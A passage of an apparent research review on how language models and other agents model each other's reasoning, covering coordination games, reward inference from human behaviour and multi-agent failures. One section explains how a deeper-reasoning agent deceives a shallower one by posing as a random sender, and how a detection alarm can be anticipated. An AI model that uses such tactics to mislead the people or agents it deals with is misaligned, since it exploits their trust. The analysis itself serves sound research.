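A model that adjusts to its opponents may be reasoning about them, or it may be extending a pattern in the numbers it has seen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to separate these explanations with GPT-5 and Qwen3-Plus. Fifty agents running the same model had to decide whether to join a public project. An agent that joined received

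θ + β·N − p

where θ is the agent's private benefit, N is the number of agents who join, p is the cost and β measures how much each participant helps the others. An agent that stayed out received nothing.

Suppose the private benefits are 0, 1, 2, ..., 49, β is 0.25 and the cost is 34.99. In equilibrium, the 20 agents with the highest benefits join. The agent with the lowest benefit among them, 30, gains 30 + 5 − 34.99 = 0.01. The next agent has a benefit of 29 and would lose 0.74 by joining as the twenty-first participant. This calculation depends only on the current cost, so earlier costs should make no difference to an agent that reasons its way to the equilibrium.

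The experiments used the same six costs in different orders. In two orders, the costs rose or fell steadily. In the others, they jumped between high and low values, either converging on the middle or spreading out from it. The table shows the typical gap between the number of GPT-5 agents that participated, out of 50, and the equilibrium number.

| Order of costs | β = 0.25, no history | β = 0.25, last three rounds shown | β = 0.75, last three rounds shown |
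|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Converging | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Spreading out | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the models mainly extrapolate, because history helped most when there was a steady trend. The converging sequence, which has no steady trend, supports this. Agents given three rounds of history did about as well on it as agents in a separate test who saw a single cost and no history. Typical errors in that test were 6.7 and 14.0 for the two values of β. But the spreading sequence has no steady trend either, and its errors were much smaller than those in the separate test.

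Without history, an agent sees only the current cost and cannot know the order, yet the typical error ranged from 6.2 to 17.2. Something other than extrapolation must have contributed to those differences, and it may have affected the other results too.

Even a good reasoner would use past participation to learn how the others behave, because these agents often departed from the equilibrium. Using history is therefore not a sign of shallow reasoning. The experiment can show that the models departed from full rationality, but not how many steps they reasoned.

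### Keeping track of what a partner knows

Some mistakes about other players have little to do with the number of reasoning steps. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to find it the obvious choice. Two copies of a model each received a profession and the same four words, in random order, and had to pick the same word without communicating.

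Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so both should choose "scalpel". If neither knows, the researchers expect them to choose "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession.

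Of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It chose the expected word almost every time, both when the two players knew each other's professions and when only one knew the other's. When only one player knew, most of the other models chose the expected word in just 20 to 30 percent of games. When neither player knew, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini struggled without that instruction.

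The written reasoning of pairs that failed often contained mistakes about who knew what. Many models treated their private information as if their partner knew it too, or ignored what the prompt said about the partner. A single number for depth cannot represent these mistakes, because a model can reason through several steps of "she thinks that I think" and still choose badly if it starts with a false belief about what the other player knows.

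The test for players who know nothing about each other is less convincing than the other two. The word list contains a clue, since a surgeon who sees "fabric" and "stitches" could guess that the partner is a tailor and reasonably choose "stitches". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it recognise the intended associations. The test had only ten scenarios, and no people took it for comparison.

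### How rational people expect models to be

When people play against language models, the outcome also depends on how deeply people think the models reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) asked 72 students to play a three-player version of the two-thirds game for a prize of £3. The students' average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4 to 15 percent.

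Eleven students chose 0 against the models. Six said the models could reason their way to that answer. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize, although all three players would tie if they chose any same number.

The students overestimated their opponents, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50, the usual level-0 guess. The mistake did not hurt the students in this game, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. Even a player who chose 0 would win, since the target would be 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

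Part of the difference in guesses may come from practice, because every student played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was also the first task overall. Without that session, the difference between the average guesses shrinks from 6 to about 4 and loses statistical significance. Expectations of deep reasoning may be more accurate for later models. Teo, Alekseenko and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models guessed about 18 on average in similar games, compared with 37 for people.

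### Testing whether one number is enough

All the models in these experiments are weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro come closest. Teo's and CHBench's models are much older, and the models the students played against are older still. The low levels of reasoning in the older studies are therefore a poor guide to how current models play, especially when those models can reason at length before answering.

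To test whether a depth parameter describes current models, researchers could start with Zhang and Sarkar's games and use the same wording for every level. Each model should play with and without written reasoning, and with and without information about its opponent. Some opponents should change level partway through a game, which would show directly whether a model revises its estimate of the opponent's level. The score should be the expected payoff against the opponent's actual mixture of actions, so that a model does not lose points for choosing a better reply than the one marked correct.

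The researchers should then use each model's choices in some of the games to predict its choices in the rest. They could compare predictions that assume a fixed level of reasoning, a level that adapts up to some maximum, or a simple rule such as counting past moves or extending a trend. A fixed level describes a model well only if it gives the best predictions and stays the same when the games are reworded. If an adaptive level predicts better, the useful number is the model's maximum level.

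## What goes wrong when the assumed reasoning ability is wrong

A deeper opponent can predict an agent that underestimates its reasoning and exploit the mistake, while an agent that overestimates another's reasoning may treat ordinary actions as deliberate signals. In some games the direction of the error makes no difference. In the A-or-B game from *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, agents scored 0 whether they underestimated or overestimated their partner's theory-of-mind order by one. The direction matters more when one agent gains by misleading the other, or when one is trying to learn what the other wants.

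### How a deeper agent misleads a shallower one

A level-k agent in a finite hierarchy has models only of agents below level k, because a model of a deeper agent would have to contain a complete model of the level-k agent itself. When it meets a deeper opponent, it therefore explains the opponent's moves with whichever shallower model fits best. The opponent can predict which model that will be, and choose its moves so that the agent settles on one that suits the opponent.

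Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, show this with I-POMDP agents that play an ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of 1 unit, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. (The levels given here are one higher than in the paper, which starts counting at −1.)

The level-1 receiver believes that the sender is one of three level-0 types. One type makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as they can and raise their offers after a rejection; one wants at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. The receiver can get more from these two types by rejecting low offers until better ones arrive. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

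A level-2 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two self-interested types would almost never make, and then offers much less. The receiver goes on accepting. On average, the sender keeps 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expects it to.

The receiver cannot detect the trick with Bayes' rule alone, because the rule only compares the receiver's models with one another. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of 12 offers, so no sequence can rule one out. The receiver also needs to check whether its best model fits the evidence.

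### An alarm for behaviour that no model explains

The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) adds two such checks, which the receiver runs after each round on every type of sender it considers.

In one check, the receiver looks for unusual patterns in the offers. It simulates 200 sequences that a sender of the given type might have produced and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails the check. For example, a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers about equally often, so a long run of 0.1s would shrink much more than the sequences simulated for that type.

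The other check compares the receiver's total earnings with the amount expected from that type of sender. Random offers average 0.5, so a receiver that accepts everything should have about 3 units after six rounds. A genuinely random sender would leave it with 1 unit or less in fewer than one game in 200.

The receiver permanently drops any type that fails either check. When no types remain, it concludes that it faces an opponent outside its models and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer. This also hurts the receiver, but a sender that reasons more deeply can foresee the rejections and so has a reason to avoid triggering them.

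With the alarm in place, the level-2 sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. A more equal split does not always leave the receiver better off, though, as its average earnings per round show:

| Sender | Without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, wants at least 0.1 | 0.1 | About 0.2 at best, under 0.05 in some settings |
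| Level 2, wants at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only with both checks at a lenient setting |
| Genuinely random | 0.5 | About 0.4 with lenient settings |

Even if a single setting achieved the best result in each row, the receiver would gain about 0.1 per round against the first sender and lose about 0.1 against a random one. The alarm would then help on average only if such deceivers were more common than random senders.

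At the lenient setting of 0.1, each check accepts only the middle 80 percent of simulated results, so it wrongly rejects a genuine random sender about one time in five. At 0.3, it does so more than half the time. The receiver repeats the checks every round and never reinstates a rejected type, so the risk of a false alarm builds up over the game. Over a whole game, the chance of a false alarm was a little below one half with both checks at 0.1, and a false alarm was almost certain at strict settings.

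The alarm worked better in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two games, and the row player knows which one it is but the column player does not. The table shows what the row player wins from the column player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
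| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, a level-0 row player expects a random column and plays top, which wins 2 on average instead of about 0.67. A level-1 column player who sees this infers that it is in game 1, chooses middle and loses nothing. A level-2 row player therefore plays bottom first. The column player then infers that it is in game 2, chooses left and loses 4. This trick produced an average gap of 7 points between the players' rewards.

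A level-3 column player recognises the trick and chooses right, so the row player loses 2 by playing bottom. The level-2 row player has no model of such an opponent and attributes the choice to chance. With the alarm, it notices that the opponent's play doesn't fit its model and switches to top, the row with the better worst case. The column player's best reply is then middle, and both get 0. In a zero-sum game, this fallback guarantees the agent a minimum payoff however deeply its opponent reasons, but in the ultimatum game it only ends cooperation that could have benefited both players.

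Alon and colleagues assume that behaviour fits none of the agent's models only when the other player reasons at an unexpected depth. In practice, a wrong prior or an unusually noisy partner could also set off the alarm. A generous partner could too, because the earnings check is also triggered when the receiver earns more than expected. The agent cannot tell from the alarm what the deceiver wants or how to respond. The threat was effective in these simulations because every deceiver knew exactly how the alarm worked. An opponent that did not foresee the fallback would have no reason to behave better, and both players would lose.

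### People who act and people who teach

Overestimating someone's reasoning causes a different problem for machines that learn what people want by watching them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of demonstrator. A literal human acts only to achieve the goal, while a pedagogic human also chooses actions to teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is pedagogic.

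In their example, a robot has to learn whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If they may not, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 percent probability that the grass is allowed and then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 33 percent, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to 0, because a pedagogic human would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

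The table gives the average squared error of the robot's final probability, where 0 is perfect:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.250 | 0 |

A robot and a human do best together when both are pedagogic. A pedagogic robot with a literal human does worst, because the robot becomes certain on weak evidence. A literal robot with a pedagogic human only learns less than it could.

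Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every game in which the human and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and U the shared payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The proof does not require the human to be fully rational, and it works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning.

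The theorem ranks the results of the four pairs, but it does not rank the losses from choosing the wrong robot. Suppose the four payoffs, in the order above, are 10, 2, 1 and 0. The wrong robot then loses 8 points with a pedagogic human but only 1 with a literal human. A designer who thought both kinds of people equally common would choose the pedagogic robot, which averages 5 points, over the literal robot, which averages 1.5. The theorem does guarantee that the literal robot's worst result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's, so the literal robot is the safer choice for a designer who knows nothing about the people involved.

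Evidence from real demonstrations favours the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the robot had to infer which were safe. Some participants earned only their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would also receive that learner's points.

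As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that not everyone who was asked to teach taught the way the model assumed. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten points, to 90 percent, which was not enough to explain the whole result. The people asked to teach must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

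Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' actions better did not help. Milli and Dragan show in a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. Three people have goal A, and six have goal B. Of those with goal A, two turn left and one goes straight on. Of those with goal B, two go straight on and four turn right. An accurate model puts the chance of going straight on at one third for either goal, so a robot that assumes both goals are equally common learns nothing from that choice. A worse model keeps the chance at one third for goal A but raises it to two thirds for goal B. The observed actions are a quarter as probable under this model as under the accurate one, but the robot now correctly infers that someone who goes straight on is more likely to have goal B. The worse model does better because its error offsets the robot's wrong assumption that the goals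 are equally common.

### How much error reward learning can tolerate

People depart from ideal reasoning in many ways besides limited depth of reasoning. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and noisy choice, and had a robot infer their rewards. When the robot knew the person's exact bias, seven of the eight kinds could help it infer rewards better than it could from a fully rational person.

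In a driving simulation, a robot watched a driver and estimated which of four possible rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever speed the driver preferred, so the manoeuvre revealed almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The robot typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50 percent after watching the three-step driver, and 25 percent, no better than chance, after watching the seven-step driver.

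That advantage depends on the robot having the right model. If it took a biased person for a rational one who sometimes makes mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they have not considered a large one further away. A robot that assumes foresight concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, a robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

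Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the model of human behaviour affect the learned reward. They first proved that when actions are continuous, the model can be almost exactly right in every state and still lead to a reward that is very far from the true one. The proof uses an imaginary person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the robot's data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

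Their second theorem gives a limit under a further condition:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward, and θ̃ for those the robot learns. D is the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the model's, and c is a positive constant. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that behaviour responds smoothly and consistently to changes in the reward. If an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it must not become attractive again as the reward rises further.

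Halving D halves the upper limit on the error. Hong and colleagues conclude that improving the model will steadily improve the learned reward, but reducing this limit does not guarantee a smaller error, as Milli and Dragan's example shows. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single correct reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot identify one.

In experiments, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft, and many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually blended in the recorded behaviour. The error in the inferred landing site fell as the model became more realistic. This is reassuring, but each step moved the model directly towards the real behaviour. A designer who corrects one bias and leaves another might not see the same steady improvement.

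Recent work suggests that some errors matter much less than others. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assuming the wrong choice precision only rescales the learned reward. A robot maximising one person's reward would act the same way despite the error, but the error would matter if the robot had to weigh that person's wishes against someone else's. Rescaling the reward does not correct the mistake of assuming that a short-sighted person is far-sighted.

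Other researchers have tried to rely less on a fixed model of people. Earlier methods usually assume that people act the same way throughout, but someone new to a task improves with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from a person who is still learning, and needs weaker assumptions than noisy optimality. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from people's behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known. This avoids having to specify how people reason, provided they behave similarly in the tasks that matter.

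### Poor models of teammates

Agents on the same team can also fail because they misjudge one another, even without deception. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "deficient theory of mind" among six ways teams of language-model agents can fail inside a single organisation. Here the term means that an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what its teammates know, want or will do. The agent may then repeat work, leave a task undone because it expects another agent to do it, or fail to pass on information.

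In their hypothetical example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts that demand for retro game consoles will rise by 300 percent. The inventory agent orders a huge stock, assuming prices will stay the same. Meanwhile, the pricing agent raises prices by 250 percent, and customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. The inventory agent could have prevented this with one step of reasoning, by predicting how the pricing agent would respond to the same forecast. A rule that the company sets prices before ordering stock would also have worked, without any theory of mind.

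Reid and colleagues suggest detecting the problem by having each agent write down, before it acts, what it expects the others to do, and comparing these forecasts with what happens. If agents that do well alone make many wrong forecasts, their models of one another are probably inaccurate.

This test could miss agents that forecast correctly but do not use the forecast. *EnactToM* (2026) found that several models did much better on direct questions about what others believe than on tasks that required them to act on such beliefs. A wrong forecast also does not show which assumption was wrong. Rocca and colleagues examined failed coordination between language models and recorded separately whether a model misjudged its own knowledge, its partner's knowledge, or what its partner knew about it.

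It is not known how often poor peer modelling causes failures in practice. Reid and colleagues noted in July 2025 that there was little data on real failures of agent systems, partly because companies have reason not to disclose them.

### Comparing the losses directly

To find out which error is safer, researchers would need to vary an agent's real reasoning depth and the depth its partner assumes independently, and measure the loss compared with a partner that assumes the right depth. The games should range from fully shared interests to complete conflict. If conflict makes underestimation dangerous, the loss from underestimating should grow relative to the loss from overestimating as conflict increases. The test should report both the average and the worst loss, because Milli and Dragan's ranking determines neither. It guarantees only that the literal robot's worst payoff is at least as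 good as the pedagogic robot's. Some opponents should be noisy or generous but not deceptive, to test whether an alarm like Alon and colleagues' prevents more harm than it causes.

For reward learning, the most useful experiment would have people teach an actual robot, since the teachers in Milli and Dragan's data thought they were teaching another person. One robot should assume its teachers are literal, another should assume they are pedagogic, and a third should update the probability of each as it watches. The third might avoid most of the loss from assuming the wrong kind of teacher, but only if people resemble one of its two models.

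The researchers could give some teams of language models an accurate description of what each member knows and intends to do, and give other teams a fixed order in which to act. If the description prevents most failures, poor modelling of teammates was probably the cause. If the fixed order works just as well, a company could avoid these failures without improving its agents' theory of mind.
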